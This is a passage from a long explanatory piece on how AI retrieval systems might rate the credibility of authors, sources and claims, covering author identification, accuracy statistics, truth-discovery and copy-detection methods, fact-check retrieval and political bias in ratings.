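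The right size for the penalty depends on what other information the system has. Suppose the epidemiologist's newspaper articles are right 95% of the time, and that her editor catches half of her mistakes. Her Substack posts, which have no editor, would then be right 90% of the time. If the system can identify her as the author of a post, the lack of an editor justifies lowering her score by about 5%. The hand-set weights lower it by 47%, from 0.75 for established news to 0.40 for user-generated pages. Most of that reduction makes sense only if the system can't identify her, which is why some designs use partial pooling to combine the platform's average with the writer's own record.

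## Can a system rate individual authors?

Most of the penalty that a platform imposes on a good writer would disappear if the retrieval system had a record of who she was and how often she had been right. To build that record, the system has to identify the author of a page, link the page to the author's work on other sites, collect checkable claims, score them, and limit the score to the subject of those claims. A mistake in an early step affects the later ones. If the system credits the epidemiologist with a namesake's articles, it will score her partly on someone else's claims.

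### Who wrote the page?

A language model can usually find the byline in a text, but names aren't unique. A system that treats every Maria Garcia as one person merges many careers, and one that treats "M. Garcia" and "Maria Garcia" as different people may split one career in two. Merging does more harm because the system counts one person's errors against another, while splitting only shortens a person's record. Software can tell namesakes apart by comparing employers, co-authors, subjects and links between pages. Blogs often lack these details, which scientific papers usually include.

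If someone has used the same pen name for ten years, a system can score that name without knowing who is behind it. This fails only when the writer changes names or several people share one. Most articles in *The Economist* carry no byline, so a system can rate only the publisher.

Ghostwriting makes it unclear what an author score should measure. If a press officer writes a chief executive's articles, the executive's record reflects the press officer's care and any checks the company makes. That record can still be useful as long as the same people keep doing the work. Similarly, an epidemiologist who has an AI model draft her newsletter but checks every figure herself can fairly keep her old score. If she stops checking, the score becomes misleading, and the byline doesn't show the change.

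Several schemes attach a firmer identity to a name.

| Signal | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ORCID iD, a free number for researchers | Which of several namesakes wrote a paper, especially if the journal added the entry | Whether the researcher is competent, or who she legally is, since researchers register themselves |
| Verified account | Depending on the platform, that someone checked an identity document, that an employer confirmed a job, or only that the owner pays a subscription | Whether the owner wrote the post |
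| Signed content credentials, a tamper-evident record attached to a file | That the file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular digital key signed it | Whether the signer's account of its origin is honest |

These signals help with linking, but none of them is evidence that a claim is true. They can also be missing, since most bloggers have no ORCID iD and a site can strip out a photograph's credentials when it copies the image.

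### Google's author markup

Google made the largest attempt to put authorship into search results. Search Engine Land's *It's Over* (2014) traces the idea to a 2007 Google patent called Agent Rank, which described scoring authors by the trust signals pointing at their signed work and using those scores in ranking. In June 2011 Google began to support tags that linked an article to its writer's profile, which was soon hosted on Google's new social network, Google+. The profile also linked back to the website, so a site couldn't simply borrow a famous name.

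In return, Google might show the author's photograph beside the result. Hung (2011), a Google engineer, presented the related Google+ features as a step towards helping people find high-quality content. Google also said it might one day use the data in ranking.

Few writers took part in Google Authorship. Stone Temple Consulting sampled 500 authors at 150 major media sites and found that 48% had no Google+ profile and another 22% had one that didn't link to the site. The firm also examined 20 sites with author pages. Thirteen had tried to add the authorship markup, and ten of those had made errors. In one case, Google credited an article to only the second of its two authors because the first hadn't linked to a profile.

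From early 2012, Google tried to identify authors itself where this information was missing. It once wrongly named Truman Capote, who had died 28 years earlier, as the author of a *New York Times* article.

Google removed the photographs in June 2014 and ended the programme that August. John Mueller of Google attributed the decision to low adoption and low value to searchers, who clicked much the same way with or without the author's details. Search Engine Roundtable quotes him as writing that the information could "even distract from those results".

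Neither reason shows whether an author's past accuracy predicts the accuracy of the next article. Google was measuring clicks, and the data behind an author's photograph could still be useful for ranking even if nobody clicked on the photograph. A language model can also read an ordinary byline, so an AI system needs markup much less than Google did in 2011. Linking is still difficult, though, and a mistake like the Capote one would do more damage in a system that scored people than in one that displayed their pictures.

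### Nine true claims out of ten

Once the system has identified the right author, it needs claims that can be shown to be true or false, such as "the vaccine halved admissions", rather than opinions such as "the government should have acted sooner". Existing data about people rarely help because they tend to measure something other than accuracy. For example, the scores that Yao and colleagues used for basketball players measured fame.

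Suppose a checker examines ten of the epidemiologist's claims and finds nine true. Her track record is 90%, but ten claims are a small sample, and a luckier or unluckier ten would have given a different figure. A 95% interval gives the range of long-run rates that fit the sample reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval, as Kumar and Chopra did for their error rates. For a share p of n claims, with z = 1.96:

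centre = (p + z² ÷ 2n) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

With p = 0.9 and n = 10, the centre is 0.789 and the half-width 0.193, so the interval runs from about 60% to 98%. She could be more accurate than most newspapers or wrong two times in five. A writer who was right only 60% of the time would still get at least nine out of ten right about once in twenty tries.

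| True claims | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 83% to 94% |
| 900 of 1,000 | 88% to 92% |

The first two intervals overlap so much that a system couldn't safely rank either writer above the other. A hundred checked claims would give a usable estimate, but somebody has to check each one, and a writer who makes two checkable claims a month needs more than four years to produce that many.

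Scoring an author separately on each subject leaves even less data for each score. Suppose six of the epidemiologist's ten claims were about vaccines, all true, and four were about the economy, three of them true. The intervals would be 61% to 100% for vaccines and 30% to 95% for the economy. A single score would hide any difference between the subjects and let her reputation in medicine support her views on interest rates, but two scores would each rest on very little evidence. *Automated Fact Checking* (2018), a review of the field, notes that there may be too little data to build a profile of a politician on a new topic. Partial pooling can supplement a thin record with an average, but it adds no evidence about her.

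A developer also has to decide how broadly to define each subject. If the subject is "medicine", a heart surgeon's record would count towards claims about epidemics, but an author might make only three claims about "flu vaccines in people over 65" in a whole career.

### Does a speaker's history predict the truth?

Fact-checkers have rated politicians' claims more often than anyone else's, so researchers have tested author records mainly on politicians. Wang (2017), in *Liar, Liar Pants on Fire*, collected 12,836 short statements that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, had rated, using a six-grade scale from "pants on fire" to "true". Each statement comes with a history of the speaker's ratings. Mitt Romney's had 19 statements rated "pants on fire", 32 "false", 34 "barely true", 58 "half true" and 33 "mostly true". The history leaves out statements rated "true", so a system can't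 use it to calculate what share of a speaker's claims were right.

Wang trained a neural network to predict the grade. Using the text alone, it graded 27.0% of the 1,283 test statements correctly, compared with 20.8% for always guessing the most common grade. Adding the speaker's history lowered its accuracy to 24.1%. Adding everything known about the speaker and the setting raised it to 27.4%, or about five more correct answers than with text alone.

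Other researchers gained much more from speakers' records. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Processing for Fake News Detection* (2018), one team improved accuracy by 21% when it replaced Wang's histories with a larger collection. Its model gave more weight to the speaker's record than to the statement it was judging.

Such gains need careful checking. Wang warns that each speaker's history includes the rating of the current statement, which researchers must subtract before they train a model. If they don't, and the speaker has only one rated statement, the history reveals that statement's rating.

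Even a genuine gain from using a speaker's record may not carry over to ordinary writing. Pelrine, Imouza and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Misinformation Mitigation*, left speakers' histories out of their tests, mainly because PolitiFact doesn't choose statements at random. A senator might make 1,000 factual statements in a year, 950 of them true. If fact-checkers examine 20 of the false ones and 5 of the true ones, her published record will show only 20% of her statements as true. A program that used this record might predict the rating of her next fact-checked statement very well. But a retrieval system would mostly retrieve her other statements, which are true far more often than the record implies.

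A fair record of an author's accuracy would need a random sample of everything the author has said, including unremarkable claims. That is possible in principle, and language models could reduce the work by extracting the claims and gathering evidence. But their mistakes would affect the score, so people would still have to check some of their verdicts.

### What models do with an author's name

Models respond to information about authors even when it includes no track record. In *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, research done at Leiden University, Abolghasemi (2026) gave three models questions, each with up to ten retrieved documents. Only one document in each set contained the answer, and the models had to cite the documents they used. A label on each document stated whether a human or a language model had written it. Abolghasemi then swapped the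 labels without changing the text.

In one test with human-written documents, 57% of Llama 3's citations were correct on average when the useful document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written. When the labels were swapped, the figure was 46%. Across all the tests with unchanged text, labelling the useful document as human-written improved two measures of citation quality by 3 to 15 percentage points. The answers changed less, and not consistently, so the label mainly affected which document was cited.

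Abolghasemi also replaced the word "human" with personal names from a list that GPT-4 generated, and the bias towards human authorship remained. The names came with no information about expertise or track record, so any plausible byline might have had the same effect. The models tested are old (the GPT-4 version dates from March 2023), and a current one might behave differently.

The preference for human authors also appears outside citations. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked 556 people and 13 models which of two passages better matched a literary style. Labeling a passage human-written instead of AI-generated made people 13.7 percentage points more likely to choose it and models 34.3 points more likely. Style is a matter of taste, though, and a model might rely less on the label if it could check a fact.

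Tests of current models show smaller effects that vary by document. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to mark the writing quality of four documents from 0 to 10, changing only a filename such as "Document_from_Sergey". The 10,944 marks were enough to detect very small differences. Marks under human and AI labels differed by 0.1 to 0.2 points on average, but for one document the choice of filename moved Claude's mark by as much as 0.85. Gemini marked one text 0.24 points higher under the name Chen than under Sergey, and another 0.35 points lower. Because the effect of a name depends on the document, a developer can't remove the bias by subtracting a fixed amount for each name.

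Studies of AI peer reviewers disagree about how much an author's standing matters. *Prestige over merit* (2025) found that revealing authors' identities reduced recommendations to reject by about 25% on identical papers, and Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Justice in Judgment*, found a strong bias based on affiliation. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), whether an author was famous or obscure made no detectable difference to two models' scores or to the errors they caught. These results may be compatible, because papers from low-prestige institutions in *Prestige over merit* received nearly the same quality scores as the others but more rejections. A test that measured only scores could have missed most of the effect.

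Hiding the author's name during ranking would avoid much of this, and a developer could then add a separate author score whose basis is known. But models can sometimes work out who wrote a text, so removing the byline may not be enough.

### Credentials or track record?

A credential, such as a medical licence or a university post, shows that someone once met a standard. It relates to a subject, usually takes years to earn, and is available from a writer's first article. A track record is more direct evidence of a writer's credibility, but most writers don't have one.

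Suppose half of all health newsletters come from careful writers who are right 95% of the time, and half from careless ones who are right 70% of the time. A careful writer is 2.6 times as likely as a careless one to get exactly nine out of ten claims right, so that record raises the chance that the writer is careful from 50% to 72%. Suppose also that 80% of careful writers have a relevant degree but only 20% of careless ones do. Knowing only that the writer has a degree raises the chance to 80%. After twenty claims with eighteen right, the record alone raises it to 87%. With these invented but plausible figures, credentials deserve more weight at first and records deserve more later.

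An author's accuracy record also depends on how hard their claims are to get right. A writer who repeats official statistics might score 99%, while a reporter who uncovers fraud might score 90% and be much more valuable. Comparing writers on the same disputed questions would be fairer, but few address the same ones.

Models may already give credentials too much weight. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added a line to exam questions saying that someone with a given level of expertise favoured a particular answer. One small DeepSeek model answered 54% of a set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. Its accuracy rose to 92% when a "board-certified physician" endorsed the right answer and fell to 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. A first-year student's wrong endorsement lowered it only to 52%. The model also became more confident when the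 physician misled it.

Some deference is sensible for a model that gets nearly half the questions wrong. Still, the physician gave no reasons, and the credential was only a phrase in the prompt. Schuster and colleagues found that an academic title gave a person little advantage, perhaps because a title is irrelevant to where a fictional company has its headquarters. Medical credentials on medical questions are a harder test. The 11 models that Mammen and colleagues used had at most 32 billion parameters.

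A system should confirm a credential with whoever issued it, such as a medical register, before giving it any weight. Unconfirmed credentials have misled newspapers. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, reports on three widely published "experts" who appear not to exist.

### Objections to scoring people

An author score favours people who have already published a lot. A careful newcomer, like a new website, may rank low because she has no record, and so attract few readers or fact-checkers who could help her build one. A system could reduce this disadvantage by examining her evidence more closely, but probably not eliminate it.

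Rating individual authors could also expose anonymous writers. To build a long record, a system might link a whistleblower's pseudonym to articles under her real name. Models are becoming good at this kind of inference. Gloire and Mitra (2026) found in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* that models could use titles and abstracts to narrow down who probably wrote anonymised papers more efficiently than people could. The safest rule is to treat each pseudonym as a separate author unless the writer has publicly connected them. This rule lets a dishonest writer escape a bad record by changing names, but exposing a whistleblower could get her fired or worse.

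Some critics object to scoring named people at all. In spring 2026 the Australian-born lawyer Aron D'Souza launched Objection, a company backed by the investor Peter Thiel, to judge claims in the media. According to Salon (2026), anyone could file a complaint against an article for $2,000 or more. Investigators gathered evidence, and a group of language models issued a verdict that fed into an "Honor Index" attached to the journalist's name. City AM's *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel* reports that the company also planned to mark journalists down for using anonymous sources. Parmar (2026), in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism*, reports that Objection's site went offline after late May, and D'Souza said the team was retooling it because customers wanted more complex investigations.

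Some of these faults are specific to Objection's design. Paying complainants chose which articles it examined, so a reporter with rich enemies would collect more verdicts than one without. Penalising anonymous sources would lower the scores of reporters who expose wrongdoing, whether or not their stories were true. A score based on a random sample of claims, checked only for accuracy, would avoid both problems. Such a score would still follow a person from job to job, and an error could harm someone far less able to challenge it than a newspaper.

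In *Everyone will try to credential news creators in 2027. Nobody should*, Nelson (2026) rejects badges and proposes four questions for both creators and news organisations: who pays them, where they stand, how they know what they know, and what they do when they are wrong. She opposes a permanent mark partly because the answers can change. The Lenfest Institute's *The Creator Journalism Trust Framework* (2025) has a longer checklist, including an identifiable byline, prompt corrections and a record of accurate coverage.

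A retrieval system could pass such answers to the model as a short description, which worked best when Ge and colleagues tested ways of presenting source ratings. A description is fairer than a number alone because a reader can see the basis for the rating. But most of the questions are about conduct, and a writer who discloses every sponsor and corrects every known mistake can still be wrong quite often.

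Data protection law limits what a developer may do with either approach. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a reliability score for an identifiable writer is personal data even if it comes entirely from public articles. The developer needs a legal basis for the score, must take reasonable steps to keep it accurate, and generally has to disclose it if the writer asks. The regulation also restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score could count as such a decision if a lender relied heavily on it. It remains unclear whether pushing a freelancer's articles out of AI answers is a comparable harm. Rating only domains doesn't avoid the law entirely, because a score for a self-hosted newsletter is in effect a score for its owner.

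Defamation law applies when a company tells other people something false and damaging about someone. In the United States, a score is fairly safe if the company presents it as an opinion and discloses the underlying facts, and a public figure would have to prove that the company knew its statement was false or recklessly ignored the truth. In England, the writer has to show serious harm to her reputation, after which the company usually has to prove that the statement was true or rely on another defence, such as honest opinion. A writer would probably have the strongest case if the system confused her with a namesake and called her unreliable because of that person's articles, since the rating would rest on a clear factual error.

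A company could lower its defamation risk by using an author's score only for ranking and not showing it to readers. But then the author might never learn that mistakes made by someone with the same name were keeping her work out of answers. Showing her the score and the claims behind it, and correcting errors she reports, would protect her better and make the score more accurate.

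## Can a system judge the claim itself?

Rating the claim itself avoids mix-ups between authors who share a name. But a retrieval system can't visit hospitals to count admissions, so it has to check the epidemiologist's finding against other pages, and it still needs a way to rate the credibility of those pages.

Truth discovery is a family of methods that rate claims and sources together. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes the principle these methods share. A source that often supplies true information gets a high reliability score, and the system accepts information that reliable sources support. Because the two ratings depend on each other, the system starts with a guess and improves it in rounds.

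### Two rounds on a small table

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) gives an example in which three sources list the employers of five computer scientists. Only Source 1 is right about all five, but the system doesn't have that information.

| Researcher | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | MIT |
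| DeWitt | Microsoft | Microsoft | Wisconsin | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Bernstein | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft | Microsoft |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | Tie | UC Irvine |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Google | Google |

In the first round, each source has one vote, which settles the employers of four people and leaves a three-way tie for Carey's. The system then scores each source by the share of the four settled answers it matched: 1.00 for Source 1, 0.75 for Source 2 and 0.50 for Source 3.

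In the second round those scores become the weights of the votes. UC Irvine gets 1.00, AT&T 0.75 and BEA 0.50, so the system correctly chooses UC Irvine. Rescoring the sources on all five answers gives 1.00, 0.60 and 0.40. A third round would change no answers, so the system stops. (Real methods usually work with probabilities instead of firm winners, which keeps any source from reaching a perfect score.)

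### Six weak sources against one strong one

For a yes-or-no claim, there is a better weight than the share of right answers. If the sources are independent and right a share p of the time, and "yes" and "no" start out equally likely, each source should count for:

weight = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of ln 9 = 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of ln 1.5 = 0.41. A source that is right half the time has a weight of zero, because its answers are no better than coin flips. A source that is right less than half the time has a negative weight, so a "yes" from it is evidence for "no".

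Suppose the strong source reports that the vaccine halved admissions and several weak ones deny it.

| Sources denying the claim | Their total weight | Chance that the claim is true |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent weak sources | 2.03 | 54% |
| Six independent weak sources | 2.43 | 44% |
| Six weak sources that copied one another | 0.41 | 86% |

It takes six weak sources to outweigh the strong one, but the odds are close to even with either five or six, and a careful system would tell the user so. Whether the sources copied one another matters much more than whether there are five or six.

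Agreement is stronger evidence when a question has many possible answers, because sources that err independently rarely give the same wrong answer. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava therefore multiply the odds inside the logarithm by the number of possible wrong answers. With five wrong answers, the weights rise to 3.81 for the strong source and 2.01 for a weak one, so two weak sources that agree outweigh the strong one. This assumes that all the wrong answers are equally likely, which is false for any question with a popular misconception.

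### How a system can detect copying

If we add two sources to the table of employers, both copied from Source 3, one exactly and one with Stonebraker's employer changed, a plain vote among the five sources gets DeWitt, Carey and Halevy wrong. The rescoring step then gives Source 3 a perfect 1.00 and Source 1, the only fully accurate source, 0.40. Further rounds don't correct the mistake, because the system is now judging every source against the copied answers.

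The best clue that one source has copied another is a shared mistake. *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents* (Berti-Equille, Das Sarma et al., 2009) compares this method to the way teachers catch cheating in a multiple-choice quiz. Two good students will have many right answers in common, but they are unlikely to choose the same wrong ones.

The table below applies the formulas in *Data Fusion* to two sources that are each right 80% of the time. It assumes ten possible wrong answers to each question and a copier that copies 80% of its answers.

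| The two sources give | Chance if independent | Chance if one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 64% | 77% | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | 0.4% | 16% | Multiplied by 40 |
| Different answers | 36% | 7% | Divided by 5 |

One shared mistake therefore outweighs two disagreements. To work out which source copied, the system can compare each source's accuracy on the shared answers with its accuracy on the rest. A source that is much more or much less accurate on the shared answers is probably the copier.

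A copier still gets a fraction of a vote because it may have checked some of what it copied. If the system treats it as certain that six sources copied one another, and again assumes that they copied 80% of their answers, the second source adds 0.2 of a vote and each later one adds less. Together the six count for about 1.25 votes, close to the single vote they should get.

Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava tested this on author listings for 1,263 computer science books from 877 bookstores on AbeBooks.com, and checked the results against the covers of 100 of the books. Plain voting found the right authors for 71% of those 100. Weighting the stores by accuracy raised this to 79%, discounting copied listings raised it to 83%, and doing both raised it to 87%. A vote among only the ten most copied stores was right just 58% of the time, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

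Li and colleagues point out that the method becomes ineffective when the copied source is accurate, because the copies then share few mistakes. A retrieval system can also compare wording, which would show that the epidemiologist's three pages are one report but would miss a paraphrased copy. A language model that only reads the pages makes neither check, and Schuster and colleagues found that repetition strongly sways models.

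### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Google researchers Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) applied truth discovery to a large part of the web. They argued that links mostly capture a page's popularity and proposed scoring websites by the accuracy of their facts. They used 16 programs to extract 2.8 billion simple statements from more than 2 billion pages. Each statement had a subject, a property and a value, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA".

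The programs made far more mistakes than the websites. In one of the paper's examples, four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. Five programs of varying quality read the eight pages and produce 12 votes for each nationality. The researchers estimated the reliability of each program as well as each website, so that a site would not lose trust because a program had misread it.

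The researchers scored 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites for accuracy, and 52% of the websites scored above 0.8 out of 1. In a sample of 2,000 websites, the scores were almost unrelated to PageRank. Of 15 gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by accuracy. The researchers also examined 100 sites with accuracy scores above 0.9 and judged 85 of them trustworthy. Only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5 out of 1. Most of the 15 sites they judged untrustworthy failed because their facts were trivial. A site about Hindi films can score well by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi.

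This is good evidence that popularity and accuracy are different things, but a site that is right about birthplaces may still be wrong about vaccines. The programs could extract only properties that already existed in Freebase, a public database of facts. They would have missed the epidemiologist's finding because it is too specific to fit one of those properties. The 5.6 million websites were only about a fifth of those in the data, because the others yielded too few usable statements.

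The method worked best when the researchers used Freebase to set the websites' starting scores. If a website's value for a property differed from Freebase's, they counted it as false, so a site could lose points for having newer information. They also left copying between websites out of the model, because nobody had found a way to detect it across billions of sources.

Google's researchers presented the score as an additional signal for judging websites. *Machine Knowledge* (2020) reports that the extracted facts themselves added little to Google's Knowledge Graph, its main database of facts. The Knowledge Graph required 99% precision, and too few of the new facts met that standard.

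### Asking each source separately

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes RA-RAG, a system that searches each source separately and has a language model answer the question from that source's documents alone. Most retrieval systems instead mix pages from every source before the model reads them. If a source's documents don't support the model's answer, RA-RAG replaces it with "I don't know". It then groups answers that mean the same thing and takes a weighted vote. A source can be a whole news site or one person's social media account, so a developer still has to decide what counts as one source.

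RA-RAG sets the weights in advance by truth discovery. It turns statements in the documents into test questions, such as "What causes COVID-19?", and starts with equal votes. Each source's reliability is the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out every "I don't know". With N sources, the weight is:

weight = N × reliability − 1

Among nine sources, one with a reliability of 0.9 gets a weight of 7.1, one with 0.6 gets 4.4, and one with 0.1 gets −0.1. Two sources at 0.6 can therefore outweigh one at 0.9. This weighting suits questions with many possible answers better than yes-or-no claims.

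Hwang and colleagues tested the system on three sets of questions with known answers: Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. From each set, they used 200 questions to estimate reliability and 1,400 for the test. They created nine artificial sources by having GPT-4o-mini write true and false documents and distributing these among the sources. Good sources were right 90% of the time and bad ones 10%. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions with a small model, Llama3-8B.

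| Bad sources out of nine | Ordinary retrieval | Equal votes | RA-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 74% | 74% |
| 4 | 46% | 63% | 70% |
| 5 | 41% | 56% | 67% |
| 7 | 29% | 33% | 56% |

When nearly all the sources are good, the weights add nothing, and the whole gain over ordinary retrieval comes from giving each source a separate vote. The weights matter more as the share of bad sources grows.

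Voting worked even though seven of the nine sources were bad, because each bad source chose at random among nine wrong answers. The bad sources therefore seldom agreed with one another, while the good ones did. If all seven had repeated the same lie, as in a coordinated campaign, the system would probably have rated them as the reliable ones.

Searching each source separately takes a lot of computation, so RA-RAG starts with the most reliable sources and stops once four have given a relevant answer. With 1,000 sources, this cut the number of model calls per question from 1,000 to about nine, while accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

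Hwang and colleagues also tried the reliability estimates on real sources: two politicians, whose claims PolitiFact had rated, and an X account that shares breaking news. The system checked each claim against 20 results from Google News.

| Source | Share of claims that were true | System's estimate | Claims judged correctly | Score for always giving the commoner verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 17% | 18% | 95% | 84% |
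| Politician B | 61% | 54% | 93% | 61% |
| X account | 74% | 66% | 80% | 74% |

The results for the politicians are impressive, although the news results may have included reports of PolitiFact's own verdicts. For the X account, the system did only slightly better than a program that labelled every post true. The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to having few other sources on recent events, and expect similar trouble with specialised subjects. Their estimates also need periodic updates, so a hacker who took over a trusted account could exploit its high weight until the next update.

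### Matching a claim to a published fact-check

If a professional has already checked a claim, a system can search a collection of fact-checks for the verdict and pass it to the model. This resembles ordinary retrieval, but the fact-check has to match the claim much more closely. "The vaccine halved admissions among people over 65" and "the vaccine halved infections among children" are very similar sentences that could deserve opposite verdicts. The date matters too, since a verdict on last winter's vaccine doesn't apply to this winter's.

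Fact-checkers have helped software judge claims since 2015 with ClaimReview, code that labels an article as a fact-check in a standard form. Google used it to show the claim and the fact-checker's conclusion in search results. According to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025), people in the EU saw these fact-checks more than 120 million times in six months of 2024.

In June, Google (2025) announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview and six other kinds of label, which it said were not commonly used in search and no longer added significant value for users. Full Fact, which had received Google funding for its technical work, objected that search results without the labels leave out the fact-check's conclusion and could mislead people. Google told Poynter (2025), a journalism nonprofit, that its tests had found no effect on traffic to the pages.

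Google's decision to remove the display matters less for AI systems than for people using ordinary search. The code is an open standard that any developer can still read, and Poynter reports that some fact-checkers use it to give cues to chatbots. A model can also read the verdict in the article itself.

The shortage of fact-checks is a bigger problem. Poynter counts more than 250,000 with the ClaimReview label, or about 70 a day worldwide over ten years. The supply may be shrinking. PolitiFact's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges* (2026) cites a Duke University census that found that three times as many fact-checking outlets closed as opened in 2025. The remaining outlets are unlikely to check one epidemiologist's regional figures. A system should treat a claim with no matching fact-check simply as unchecked.

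### Notes from the crowd

Social media companies have tried to cover more claims by asking users to check them. On X, users write Community Notes that correct or add context to a post, and other users rate them. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) explains that a note appears on the post only when enough raters with diverse perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate. This requirement makes it harder for one faction to publish notes on its own, but an accurate note may never appear if the subject divides people.

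Community Notes coverage of political claims has been poor. NewsGuard, which sells a rival service, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined on X about the 2026 US midterm elections (The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). Meta has replaced professional fact-checking in the United States with a similar system. Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, found notes on only 3% of the false Instagram posts that one fact-checking website had debunked. A retrieval system can therefore use a note as evidence, but the absence of one is almost no evidence either way.

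Software also writes a growing share of the crowd's notes. According to a headline listed with Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight AI bots write 50% of the notes on X. People still decide which notes appear by rating them, according to a summary of *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026). But if a note-writing bot and a retrieval system rely on the same few web pages, the note adds little independent evidence.

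### Claims that agreement can't settle

In breaking news, copies appear faster than corrections. Berti-Equille and colleagues recall that in August 2008 an obituary of Steve Jobs, who was alive, went to thousands of corporate clients before its publisher retracted it. A system that searched before the retraction might have found several pages reporting his death and none denying it. It could reduce the risk of misleading the user by tracing the reports to their origin and showing that they all rest on one source.

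A system cannot check whether a forecast, such as "next winter's vaccine will halve admissions", is true until the outcome is known. Forecasters may agree only because they used the same model. A system can check the data behind the forecast and the forecaster's past results, but it should still label the claim as a prediction.

Value judgements never acquire a factual answer. Berti-Equille and colleagues distinguish conflicts over facts from differences of opinion, such as restaurant ratings, which have no underlying true value. If a system counts its sources' votes on whether the government should pay for everyone's vaccine, it measures how popular the policy is among those sources. Part of the argument may still be factual, and the system can check the cost per hospital admission avoided without deciding how much a government ought to spend.

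Minority views are a harder case because the question does have a right answer. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, while Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium was responsible. They won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. If a system at the time had weighed ten textbooks, each right 80% of the time, against the two researchers, each right 90% of the time, it would have favored the textbooks by 13.9 to 4.4. It would then have lowered the researchers' reliability scores because they disagreed with the result.

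The textbooks were not really independent, since they repeated the same accepted view. Copy detection could not have caught this, because it relies on shared mistakes and nobody yet knew the view was mistaken. Giving all dissenters extra weight would not solve the problem, because most challenges to a medical consensus fail. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was a minority view too, and it was false. It is better for a system to report the majority view along with the dissenters' evidence, and to avoid lowering a source's score for disagreeing on an open question.

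### Checking a claim requires trusted sources

Truth discovery appears to find reliable sources without anyone choosing them. But when every source starts out equal, the result can depend on the majority, and sometimes the votes can't identify the best source. Li and colleagues illustrate their survey with three sources on the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
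|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right about all six politicians, and the survey gives Source 2's answers as the result of truth discovery. The votes alone can't produce that result. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 only about Washington and with Source 3 only about Obama, so swapping Sources 2 and 3 would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged. A method that starts with equal weights and looks only at agreement therefore has no basis for ranking Source 2 above Source 3.

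One outside fact can break the deadlock. If the system starts with the fact that Gandhi was born in Porbandar, then after the first vote Source 2 matches five of the six answers, Source 3 matches four and Source 1 matches two. Their logarithmic weights are 1.61, 0.69 and −0.69, and the second vote gives the correct birthplaces, Hawaii for Obama and Virginia for Washington. If the system had started with the false claim that Gandhi was born in Mumbai, the same calculation would have given Kenya for Obama and Maryland for Washington.

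Someone therefore has to choose a trusted starting point, such as Freebase, a fact-checker or a set of vetted websites. Li and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers can improve the results, and the starting point matters less when there are many independent sources that are usually right. But a developer who rates claims to avoid rating sources usually still relies on trusted sources, only less visibly.

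Some claims require much less trust in their source, because a program can redo a calculation or check a formal mathematical proof no matter who wrote it. The epidemiologist's finding can only partly be checked this way. If she publishes her data, a system can recalculate whether admissions halved, but it still has to rely on the hospitals' records of how many patients they admitted.

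## Are credibility ratings politically biased?

Most methods of judging credibility start with somebody's choice of what to trust. If that choice is politically biased, the answers that depend on it will be too. Many American conservatives say that professional raters of news sites lean left. Their dispute with NewsGuard, one of these raters, has mostly been about advertising, but any bias in its ratings would also affect an AI system that used them to filter pages.

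### The accusation and the defence

The critics could be right even if the raters are honest. Eighteen of NewsGuard's 100 points depend on whether a site gathers and presents information responsibly, and its analysts have to decide what that means. They are journalists, who may share the mainstream press's idea of a responsible story. An outlet that disputes the accepted account of an election or an epidemic could then lose points, while outlets that all make the same mistake see no reason to correct it. A dissenting outlet with a low score can also lose advertising. If AI systems adopt the score, their users may never learn that anyone disputed the accepted account.

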